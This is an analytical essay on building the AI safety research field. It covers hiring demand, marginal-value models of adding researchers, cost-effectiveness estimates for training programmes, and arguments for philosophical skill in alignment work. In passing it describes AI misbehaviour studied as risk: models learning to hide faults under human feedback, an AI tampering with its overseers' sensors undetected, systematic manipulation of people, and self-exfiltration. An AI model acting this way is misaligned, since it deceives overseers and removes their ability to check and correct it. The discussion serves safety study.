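The demand for information security at AI companies stands out because it got little attention in any of the MATS interviews. Security staff protect models and data from theft and attack, which matters for safety since even a well-designed safeguard is of little use on a stolen model. But most security work isn't alignment research, and the 49 per cent is partly due to 80,000 Hours choosing to advertise security jobs alongside safety jobs.

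Advertisements are also better evidence of what employers want than of what they can't find. A job that an employer fills in a week counts as much in the table as one that stays open for a year. Employers fill some posts without advertising them, and Żurek expects this to be especially common for senior jobs. She found that only 9 per cent of 349 advertisements for leaders listed research as a main skill, and concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. This may be right for directors of operations, but the finding is weak evidence about founders, who create their own jobs.

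### Demand and value

Employers know a lot about what would help them carry out their present plans, but less about whether the field needs different ones. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

The comparison is apt because most of the small organisations in the study had a single founder, a Connector who usually wanted to pursue their own idea. If MATS surveyed ten such organisations, each with a founder and nine staff, they might ask for 30 Iterators and no Connectors. But an eleventh Connector could start another organisation and employ nine more people. The survey would miss this need because that organisation doesn't exist yet. yams acknowledged that the study deliberately included little about the kinds of people needed to found new organisations.

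A second Connector might be a nuisance to an existing organisation, since they could disagree with its founder about what to study, but that disagreement might be useful to the field as a whole. A critic in the discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that the best organisations came from founders who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems. If so, Connectors and founders are often the same people, and neither group will appear in a list of vacancies.

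Employers' answers are least informative about work that hardly anyone pays for. In their study, yams and colleagues considered only research on current and expected kinds of AI, and preferred theory with a strong basis in experiment, explaining that there were few jobs or grants for other theoretical work. That is useful for someone who needs a salary to know, but it doesn't show whether such theory is worthless or badly underfunded. McAleese's headcount lists eight people at organisations that specialise in agent foundations, so even if those organisations were all desperate to hire, they would barely affect a survey of the whole field.

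What employers can pay for also depends on a few funders. Żurek guesses that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. Kidd told Haimes that in MATS's early years he tried to work out how this funder made its decisions and reproduce them, so he had the experts it consulted help choose MATS's mentors. He says MATS has since made its choices independently, though it still uses an expert committee. If the same group influences which research gets money and which mentors train newcomers, the resulting demand for staff isn't separate evidence that the group was right, though expert agreement may well be the best guide available.

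Kidd defends the emphasis on Iterators by saying that the heads of research organisations tell him they have more ideas than they can pursue and need people to carry them out. Some critics reply that all the present ideas are bad and the field needs radically new ones. Kidd asks how they would recognise a good one, since their arguments against current research are so general that they could apply to any idea. This is a fair challenge to a critic who can't say what would count as progress, but it does little to show that the existing ideas are good. Someone who has built an organisation around an idea is also unlikely to say that the field has too few alternatives.

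Haimes raised a related worry with Kidd, that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd thought this underrated Iterators. As a doctoral student in physics, he had formed and tested new hypotheses within established theories, which he considers an Iterator's work. He also recalled asking Shlegeris how to produce more people like him. Shlegeris suggested reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Yet Shlegeris mostly trains Iterators when he takes fellows at MATS. He may think Iterators are more useful at present, but ten weeks is also too short to do all that reading.

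Employers in the 2025 interviews preferred Iterators, but MATS suggests that training people to set new agendas may do more for the field than training more people to work on existing ones. Its report does not estimate how much more.

Adding more of the same kind of researcher also eventually helps less. A reader of the 2024 study suggested that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done most of the easy and useful experiments. yams disagreed, because interviewees were pursuing many different agendas, and each agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. But even if researchers can think of many more experiments to try, the last ones may not be worth doing.

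yams also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. Nobody has tested this, but it implies that, for a team of five Iterators, adding one Amplifier and one Connector would be worth more than adding 25 Iterators. The same employers who asked for 50 Iterators and one or two Connectors could agree with that estimate, because they already had their Connectors.

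## How to estimate the value of one more researcher

The thirtieth Iterator on a team would add much less than the first. Economists call the difference that one more person makes their "marginal value", and it can be low across a whole research area too. AI control could be the most useful area of research and still be a poor choice for the next newcomer if enough people already worked on it.

Someone making that choice needs to estimate five things. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the area's problems, and tractability is how far extra work would go towards solving them. Neglectedness is how few people are already working on them. Replaceability is how much of the work somebody else would have done anyway. Personal fit is how good this person would be at the work.

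### The simplest model

In the simplest model, an area of importance w with n researchers has a total value of w × ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of researchers then always adds the same amount, about 0.69w, whether the area grows from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200. One more person adds w × ln((n + 1)/n), which is about w/n. Tractability is part of w, which measures how much good comes from a given proportional increase in researchers.

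*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the reason for using a logarithm. A research area usually contains many unrelated problems, and some take thousands of times as much effort to solve as others. People tend to solve the easier ones first. If each tenfold range of effort contains about the same number of problems, researchers have to multiply their total effort by ten to solve each new batch of that size.

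The history of several fields fits this pattern. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug figures may have other causes, and he offers the law only as a good first approximation.

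Suppose foundational work has 40 people and control has 200 (these numbers are invented). If both have the same importance, w, one more person adds w/40 (0.025w) to foundational work or w/200 (0.005w) to control, so the newcomer would do five times as much good in foundational work. Control becomes the better choice only if it is more than five times as important.

Now suppose that control is 3 times as important as foundational work. Newcomers should still choose foundational work until it has a third as many people as control, which would take 27 newcomers. After that, one newcomer in four should go into foundational work and the rest into control.

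Estimating what all control research achieves and dividing by 200 would overstate the value of one more researcher. It gives the average value of a control researcher, which in this model is w × ln(200)/200, or 5.3 times what the 201st person would add.

### If returns diminish differently

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic model to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and towards the end, when they may be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young fields. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. Still, alignment is a young field, and using a square root would lower the break-even ratio from 5 to about 2.2.

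The table shows the ratio for several curves, still with 40 people in foundational work and 200 in control. For each curve, control is the better choice if its importance divided by that of foundational work is above the figure in the last column.

| Total value of n people | What one more person adds | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| w × n√n (each person makes the others more productive) | about 1.5w√n | 0.45 |
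| w × n (no diminishing returns) | w | 1 |
| w × √n | about w/(2√n) | 2.2 |
| w × ln(n) | about w/n | 5 |
| w × (1 − 1/n) (the area is nearly finished) | about w/n² | 25 |

The top row might apply if theorists need colleagues who can understand and check their work. A newcomer would then do more good in the larger area even if it were only half as important.

It may also make more sense for n to count all the years of work that have ever gone into an area, rather than the people working in it now, because newcomers can't solve the easy problems that others have already solved. Foundational work is much older than control. If, to use more invented numbers, the 40 people in foundational work had averaged 15 years each and the 200 in control 2 years each, the totals would be 600 and 400 years. Another year of work would then do more good in control, unless foundational work were at least 1.5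 times as important. This method may undervalue foundational work, because years spent on an approach that failed don't use up the easy problems in other approaches.

### Replaceability and personal fit

Suppose Joanna gets a job in AI control, and the runner-up would have been 90 per cent as good at it. Her employer gains only a tenth of the value of her work by hiring her instead of the runner-up. But the runner-up may take another job in the field and displace someone else, who does the same, until one person is left without a place. Joanna's effect on the field as a whole is roughly the difference between her and that last person, which could be much larger than the difference between her and the runner-up.

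Results are replaceable too. Cotton-Barratt points out that research left undone today will probably be done later, so the value of doing it now is that everyone has it sooner. If another team would have run the same control experiment three months later, Joanna has given the field the results three months sooner.

Researchers are probably harder to replace in foundational work, which raises the value of adding one there. A control team with a vacancy will usually fill it, whereas a line of theory may go unstudied unless one particular person takes it up. The difference is smaller if that person needs a grant that would otherwise have gone to another researcher.

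With replaceability and fit included, the value of one more person is:

Value = p × (1 − r) × w/n

Here p is the person's productivity compared with the average researcher in the area, and r is the share of their contribution that would have happened anyway. For a newcomer who would be 1.5 times as productive as the average control researcher but half as productive as the average theorist, the break-even ratio falls from 5 to 1.7. If r is 0.8 in control and 0.4 in foundational work, the ratio triples, returning to 5. These numbers are invented but not extreme, and each matters about as much as the headcounts.

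Estimating p is hardest, at least for people who might become Connectors. yams and colleagues describe Connectors' impact as highly variable, since inexperienced ones tend to contribute little while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field.

yams and colleagues also applied importance, tractability and neglectedness to types of researcher instead of research areas. Connectors scored high on importance and neglectedness, but nobody has a formula for producing them. Organisations can hardly ever hire one from outside the field, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. Iterators are easier to recruit from outside, though they may need six months or more of extra training. Amplifiers are easiest, since ordinary management experience carries over well. So even if a Connector is worth far more than an Iterator, a training programme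 may do more good by producing Iterators, if it can produce enough of them for the same money.

### Is foundational work less crowded?

The crowding argument came up around the start of 2025 in an online dispute about ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. One participant agreed that experiments on current models were valuable, but argued that an extra researcher would now do much more good in foundational work because so many fewer people do it. They also thought that without substantial progress on foundations, the field's prospects were poor no matter how many experiments it ran.

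The headcounts support the first claim if we compare theory with all other technical research. If 30 of the field's roughly 600 technical people are theorists, the others outnumber them 19 to 1. By the w/n rule, the rest of technical research would have to be more than 19 times as important as theory to be a better choice for the next newcomer.

But the headcounts don't support it when theory is compared with control. Arb Research estimated that between 5 and 50 people work on control, so control specialists may be about as scarce as theorists, and the 200 in the invented example is far too high. Someone choosing between the two has to compare them on importance, tractability and fit, because crowding makes little difference.

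The result also depends on who counts as working on the problem. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that AI safety is less neglected than it looks, because much ordinary university research overlaps with it. Counting the people who do this research would add many machine-learning academics to the experimental side and some logicians, decision theorists and philosophers of mind to the foundational side. How much each would add depends on the share of their work that is useful for alignment.

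The participant's second claim, that the field can't succeed without foundations, is about importance. If it's true, experiments are worth little until the theory exists, so the values of the two kinds of research shouldn't simply be added together. If experiments turn out to be enough, the theory may be worth little. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theoretical foundations, agrees with the participant. She told Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, that creating this theory is the key in practically any world. She also said that her strengths are in mathematics and not in policy, which is a good reason for her to work on theory but doesn't apply to a newcomer with different strengths.

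An estimate of w for foundational work also has to allow for the chance that the theory comes too late to be used. Someone who believes that control does net harm, for example by making dangerous systems look safe, should give it a negative w, and then control can't be the better choice for them, however few people work on it.

### Why an area might be empty

A problem may have few people working on it because few have noticed it, or because many have noticed it and judged it hopeless. The crowding argument does not account for this difference.

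If every researcher knew the true w of every area and moved to wherever they would add most, they would keep moving until w/n was the same everywhere. If foundational work then had a fifth as many people as control, that would be because its w was a fifth as large, and one more person would add as much to either. The low headcount is a reason to go into foundational work only if something other than good judgement is keeping people out.

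Some barriers to entering theory are unrelated to its tractability. Theory has few salaried posts, funders have mostly preferred existing agendas, and a newcomer may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. But MIRI worked on these problems for longer than anyone and then gave up technical research for advocacy. This is evidence that the problems are hard, though one organisation can fail at a problem that others could solve.

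A reasonable person might attribute part of the fivefold difference in headcount to each cause. If they split it evenly, they would lower w for foundational work by a factor of 2.2, leaving that work a 2.2-fold advantage from being less crowded. A difference in personal fit could easily outweigh that advantage.

### Researchers who don't "stack"

The model also assumes that people in the same area contribute to a shared body of work. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks strong alignment researchers do not "stack", because each starts a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's. Ten more control researchers could split up a list of planned experiments and finish it sooner, whereas ten more theorists of the kind Soares has in mind would each work alone on a new theory. That may be why small organisations founded by one Connector rarely want a second.

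Soares's view is an argument against expecting theorists to form productive teams, not against training more of them. Theorists who work on different things also don't get in each other's way. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the approach that works. The 41st then adds 96 per cent as much to the overall chance of success as the first, and the 201st adds 82 per cent as much. A newcomer should go into foundational work if a 1 in 1,000 chance of success is worth more than what they could do in control, and it makes little difference whether 40 other people are trying or 200.

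Very unequal ability causes a different problem. Suppose that two of the 40 foundational researchers produce 80 per cent of the area's useful work, and the other 38 share the rest equally. Each of the two then produces 16 times the average, and each of the 38 produces about a fifth of it. If control researchers are all about equally productive, foundational work's fivefold advantage disappears for a newcomer who turns out like one of the 38.

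A programme that trains hundreds of people could still use the average, if it finds exceptional people as often as the field has so far. Joanna can only try once, so she needs to know how likely she is to resemble one of the two. She would learn more about that from a few months of research with a good mentor than from any headcount.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd expects that a larger field would have more impact overall even if its average researcher were weaker. He also doubts that quality would fall much, because most clever people don't work on AI safety yet. He is probably right that total impact would grow, as long as weaker researchers don't take mentors' time away from stronger ones. They might, because the field is so short of supervisors.

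### Attempts to measure the value of training

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the most detailed models of field-building. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year of better or more relevant research counts as more than one QARY, and a future year counts as less.

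The expected number of QARYs from one participant comes from this formula:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of the person's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. A programme's benefit is its participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

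The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a simplified example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme leads those who do to work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, the programme produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

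The full models gave the results below. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference, and the two rows about funding individuals are there for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
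| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to the last row, a social event can produce a year of good research for about $35, which is hard to believe. The estimate assumes that a cheap evening slightly changes what many established scientists work on for years afterwards, and nobody had surveyed the guests to check. The Center for AI Safety warns that the ranking could change at other budgets, and one conference can hold only a limited number of socials.

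It calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", most of them made after brief thought and then revised. Some have a very large effect on the results. Before the adjustments for time, productivity and people leaving AI, the estimate for undergraduate stipends was 18,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 50 times the final figure. Those adjustments changed the order of the student programmes much less than they changed the totals, so the comparisons between similar programmes are more trustworthy than the totals.

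Comparing programmes that take people at different stages is harder. Holton, who has looked at the cost of producing an alignment researcher, sees MATS as the next step for many former AI Safety Camp participants. If both programmes count the same person as a researcher they produced, both will look cheaper per researcher than they are. Closing the camp to pay for more places at MATS might leave MATS with fewer good applicants. The cost per researcher should also include the supervisor's time, since Holton too sees research leads as the main bottleneck.

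The models can't be used to decide which skills to train first, because the Center for AI Safety had to assume much of the answer. It counted an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist and a professor as ten scientists. It also used its own judgement to set the relevance of each topic, and rated research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. If an AI company thinks a good engineer is worth as much as a scientist, its estimate for training engineers would be ten times as high. Comparing theorists with control researchers would require a relevance score for each, and those scores depend on what the person choosing them thinks it will take to make advanced AI safe.

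## The case for conceptual and philosophical skills

Wei Dai, John Wentworth and Joe Carlsmith have different reasons for thinking that alignment research needs more philosophical or theoretical ability. Dai, who has written about AI risk for about fifteen years, expects companies to deploy dangerous AI because of problems their leaders haven't noticed. Wentworth, who works mostly on theory, thinks the field drives people away from the hardest problems. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, thinks advanced AI systems will have to do some philosophy, and someone must work out how to make them do it well. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and a training programme based on Dai's argument would recruit different people from one based on Wentworth's.

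### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while the problem looks unsolved. For example, a chatbot that helps any user build a biological weapon has a legible problem. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy the AI without a solution. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

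He argues that solving legible problems can do harm because it removes the reasons for waiting. Suppose a company will deploy a powerful AI as soon as it has solved every problem it knows about. It knows about problem A, which will take four years to solve, but not about problem B, which a few outsiders are studying and which will take ten. The company deploys after four years, six years before anyone solves B. If extra researchers help solve A in two years, the company deploys eight years before B is solved. If they work on B instead and solve it in eight years, the company deploys four years before B is solved, which is still too early. If they persuade the company that B is serious, it waits ten years and deploys with both problems solved.

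Dai therefore thinks that making B visible matters more than working on either problem directly, and is almost as good as solving B. But once the company knows about B, further work on B brings deployment closer, so if there is also an unnoticed problem C, researchers should move on to C.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists about 25 problems that he has tried to explain. Several concern the people who will use AI. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could give that owner more power than anyone has ever had, for example over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and that power might corrupt the owner's values. No test of the AI's obedience would detect this. Dai also thinks people's moral views often come from competition for status, which exaggerates arbitrary parts of what they value. An AI that faithfully acted on such views could do terrible things on people's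 behalf.

Other problems on the list concern strategy. AI could lead to disaster in so many ways that a short pause in development might prevent hardly any of them, and a long pause might be disproportionately more valuable. AI systems might also become better than people at most work while remaining bad at philosophy, and then give bad advice on questions like these. In an older post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai complained that more people were visibly trying to improve AI's drawings of hands than its philosophical reasoning.

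Dai's argument depends on whether leaders hold back an AI that has a legible problem. One reader who replied to him doubted that they do. About a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If the company in the example would deploy after four years whatever happened, solving A in two years would do no harm, and telling the company about B would not help.

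Another reader applied this to Carlsmith. Dai had come up with the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had long asked for more philosophers to work on alignment. The reader replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its model should behave, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec. The reply is strong because it shows that a problem can be legible without delaying anything. Dai answered a similar point by limiting his claim to problems that would delay deployment. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it counts against much less of the field's work.

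Christiano replies, in Dai's paraphrase, that solving a less legible problem may require solving more legible ones first. Researchers who want to align systems more capable than themselves may first have to learn how to align current models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback was a way to build the necessary knowledge and skill. In the example, suppose nobody can start on B until A is solved, and B then takes ten years. Solving A in two years instead of four brings both deployment and the solution to B forward by two years, so deployment still comes ten years before B is solved. Work on A then does no harm, and it does good if something else sets the date of deployment, such as the time the company needs to build a capable enough model.

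Dai questions whether the prerequisites are real. He would also ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Neither can settle the question of prerequisites in general, because the same work might be a prerequisite for solving one hidden problem and irrelevant to another. Experience with current models probably helps with aligning more capable ones, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone decide what to do if power corrupts the models' owners.

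A problem may also be illegible because it doesn't matter. One reader of Dai's list argued that the longer people have known about a problem without describing a clear path from it to catastrophe, the more likely it is that no such path exists. The reader suggested recording how many hours people had spent looking for one. That would be useful, because we should worry less about a problem if fifty people have looked for a path for a year and found none than if Dai alone has thought about it for a weekend.

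Dai thinks the main weakness of his own efforts is that they have hardly reached anyone beyond LessWrong, and that someone with better public communication skills could do much more. His argument therefore supports training people to understand an obscure problem well enough to tell whether it is real, and then explain it to a chief executive or a minister, rather than training them to spend ten years on decision theory.

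### Why researchers drift towards easier problems

Wentworth agrees with much of Dai's argument but worries more that people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people who reward a model for answers they like may also teach it to hide faults they wouldn't notice.

A year earlier, Wentworth (2024) tried to explain in *The Field of AI Alignment* why most researchers choose tractable problems. He compared them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

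In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university, and each gets a place at MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is so hard, correctly realises that she has made no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. But funders can easily see Bob's results and have trouble measuring whether they help with such problems.

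If people give up on hard problems more often than on easy ones, most of a field can end up working on easy problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. If 60 per cent of those on hard problems leave each year for lack of results, and 10 per cent of those on easy problems do, then after three years about 6 people remain on hard problems and 73 on easy ones.

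The numbers would be the same if the easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth acknowledges this, but he assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The story of Alice and Bob explains how a field could go wrong without anyone noticing, but to find out whether alignment research has done so, we'd have to examine what results like Bob's are useful for.

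A researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative described this pressure in an exchange with Dai, *Why do you think this work has less value*. The researcher had been writing short pieces about how AI improves with scale, partly because the job required "legible research" that a fair number of people found useful. The researcher also worked far better with a clear way to approach a problem, and readers' objections to each piece led to the next one. Tractable problems attract people partly because working on them is more productive, at least by the researcher's own standards.

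Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from hard problems before anyone has rewarded or punished them. Carol, another of his invented researchers, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from it by trial and error. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder problem. Wentworth says that if you argued her out of this justification, she would find another. That may be true of Carol, but a researcher with good reasons for choosing the easier problem would behave the same way, and Wentworth gives no way to tell the two apart.

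He blames recruitment for the shortage of people who can do better. He says the main route into alignment had been through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks aren't skilled enough to find a starting point on the hardest problems. He thinks that takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. People can have that skill without the doctorate, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he doesn't think a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, gives people comparable general technical skill. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from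 the existing field, so that they don't learn its habits.

Fellowships don't currently select for this kind of ability. When MATS scores applicants for experimental research, it gives mathematics little weight and marks down people from distant fields, which could easily exclude a physicist. But the undergraduates Wentworth had in mind are no longer typical of every programme, since many ARENA participants now have a doctorate or are working towards one.

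Wentworth's evidence about physicists is weak, because it consists of his impressions of people he has met. He mentions the kind of people who attended the ILIAD conference on alignment theory. People who go to such a conference have probably already found a hard problem they can work on, so he may be seeing another selection effect.

Critics also question what success in physics shows. Physicists can usually find their mistakes by checking a theory against experiments or astronomical observations. Where they can't, as with string theory, they argue for years about whether elegant mathematics describes the world. Alignment theorists are often in that position. There may be many plausible mathematical models of an AI's goals, and a researcher who never works with real systems could spend years on one that leaves out whatever matters most.

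Experimenters find out sooner that they are wrong. If a team claims that inoculation prompting works, another team can train a model and check, but they only learn about the model they trained. A reader commenting on TsviBT's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) observed that Anthropic's researchers can demonstrate a phenomenon in current models and make conjectures about later ones. As far as the reader knew, the researchers had no theory that would justify great confidence that their techniques would keep working. Experimenters also need concepts before they can measure anything, as the disputes over tests for deception show.

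TsviBT, who spent about a decade on the hardest problems in alignment, compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better pictures of the moon with the naked eye. Agent foundations is like the mathematics that eventually led to calculus, which a moon mission needs but which took a very long time to develop. TsviBT thinks neither is the best approach and doesn't know what is.

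The critics seem right about the need for feedback, but their argument is more about how theorists should work than whether the field needs them. It favours people who, like Connectors, can use experiments to find out that their theories are wrong over those who only prove theorems. Wentworth's physicists might do this well, since many have been trained to.

### Where alignment needs philosophy

People who discuss alignment often have a vague idea that the problem is partly philosophical and therefore very hard. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) separates several versions of this idea.

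| Claim | Carlsmith's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment may need a lot of conceptual research | Accepts | Developers must judge, for example, whether a new kind of AI is safe before anyone has used it |
| AIs must extend human concepts to new situations in ways people would endorse on reflection | Accepts | Some situations will be too complex or too urgent for people to guide them |
| An AI's values must be exactly right, because it will run the world | Rejects | Developers should build AIs that follow instructions, not rulers |
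| An AI's concepts must survive unlimited optimisation | Rejects | They only have to survive as much as the AI will actually apply |
| People must now settle questions such as consciousness and ethics, or at least find a sure method for settling them | Rejects | People need to take the next few steps well, without knowing the whole path |

The claim about optimisation comes from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. In it, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible ends up making strange objects that it counts as paperclips but people don't. Carlsmith replies that an AI can be guided by a concept without maximising it. For example, an AI that avoids lying, but doesn't try to be as honest as possible, has less reason to look for strange cases of honesty.

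His positive argument is about how philosophers analyse concepts. They start with familiar cases, propose a general principle, and test it on unfamiliar ones. For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as a belief that is true and justified. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. The philosopher can change the definition or reject the intuition, and keeps adjusting both until they fit.

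An AI faces a similar problem when it leaves the situations it was trained on. Its developers taught it how "honest" or "harmful" applies to some cases, and it has to extend those words to others. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this. For example, two people who share moral principles can extend them differently to the use of pigs in medical experiments. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection, even if another kind would be equally rational. He expects advanced AIs to be able to do this eventually, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

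Most mistakes of this kind wouldn't be disastrous, just as people often get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it mustn't kill everyone or copy itself out of its developers' control. Carlsmith's main example of a more dangerous mistake is manipulation. It would be a catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate people systematically, but philosophers don't have a good account of which kinds of influence are manipulative, and although brainwashing clearly is, emotional rhetoric is harder to judge.

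Suppose an AI can predict that a woman will take a job if it describes the salary first, and turn it down if it describes the hours first. Both descriptions are accurate. The AI can't settle which one to use by asking her which she'd prefer, because it can also predict how she will answer each wording of that question. A more advanced AI might face choices that it couldn't explain to her at all, or that left no time to ask.

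The best reply to Carlsmith's argument, and one he partly makes himself, is that developers could first build AIs that don't go rogue, which takes little philosophy, and then use them to help with the harder questions. If this works, the field needs fewer philosophers now than the difficulty of the questions suggests. Carlsmith accepts this for issues such as how to govern space colonies, but he doubts that questions about manipulation can wait, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

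Dai replied that Carlsmith's essay understated the difficulty. Human judgements of philosophy are slow and expensive to collect, and a highly capable AI might learn to make unsound arguments that impress the judges. Philosophers also disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone or build AIs that somehow reproduce every tradition, and Dai finds neither acceptable. These objections cast doubt on whether Carlsmith's plan would succeed, but they strengthen the case for training philosophers.

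Much of the work he proposes combines philosophy with experiment. A philosopher might write a hundred borderline cases of influence, including the job offer above, and record how thoughtful people reason through them. Engineers would train a model on half the cases. The philosopher would then judge how the model reasons about the rest, and researchers would study where its reasoning departs from what people endorse.

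### Recognising the ability

People who could do this work don't necessarily have a philosophy degree. Carlsmith is less interested in the theoretical arguments of most academic papers than in examples of people extending a principle to a new case as they face it. He also thinks philosophy draws on the analytical reasoning of good lawyers, the calibrated judgement of good forecasters, and a feeling for language.

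TsviBT considers the ability to doubt one's own ideas the most important skill for the hardest technical problems. A researcher has to come up with an exciting proposal and then find the fundamental reason it can't work, even while hoping it will attract collaborators or money. TsviBT recommends practising on other people's proposals for safe AI. A newcomer might break five of them, then write one or two of their own and break those too. They should start with complete proposals, because someone who studies a single component can move the difficulty into another component without noticing.

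After each proposal fails, the researcher should ask whether every proposal of that kind must fail, then try to refute that conclusion. They should also defer to others as little as possible, especially about background assumptions, because people often go years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they study.

Alice showed some of this ability when she understood why her problem was so hard. A funder who looked only for results would have counted her months of work as a failure. The funder could instead have asked her to write down exactly what made the problem hard, then asked experienced researchers to judge her explanation.

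Training programmes could use similar tests. They might give applicants a few days to find the deepest flaw in a published proposal, then ask them to repair it and attack the repair. They could ask applicants for Carlsmith's kind of work to define manipulation, then show them a case that their definition gets wrong. To find the communicators Dai wants, they could have applicants explain an obscure problem to a civil servant, then check whether the civil servant can explain it to someone else.

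Marking these tests fairly would be difficult. One reader of Dai's essay proposed developing a test of philosophical competence and checking that it ranked philosophers in the same order as outside assessors. But the assessors might favor people who reason as they do. A test could reduce the number of candidates who need weeks of conversation with several experts, though it probably couldn't replace those conversations.

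Mentoring would have to change too. Many fellows now choose a mentor's project and learn to carry it out. TsviBT would give motivated students the most abstract advice that still helps, as a climbing coach might tell a pupil to try a wider variety of moves instead of showing her where to put her foot. Such advice leaves the student room to develop a way of thinking that the mentor doesn't have, but it also makes the student's progress harder for either of them to judge.

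TsviBT admits that working on the hard problems hurts people's careers, though they can make up for some of the harm by also doing more legible work. TsviBT would rather people openly decided that the sacrifice was too great than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed those problems.

### What philosophers do at AI companies

Jobs for theorists are scarce, but AI companies now provide some. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), published in March by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, named four philosophers at Anthropic, including Carlsmith and Amanda Askell, and five at Google DeepMind. In July the site added that Harvey Lederman was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech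 boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

Much of their work concerns how models should behave. *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* (2026), an Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reports that Askell led the latest version of Claude's constitution, a 78-page document of rules and principles that Anthropic published in January 2026. The constitution includes many rules that forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good than harm. Writing it therefore required deciding when an AI should follow a strict rule and when it should weigh the consequences, which is a traditional question in ethics.

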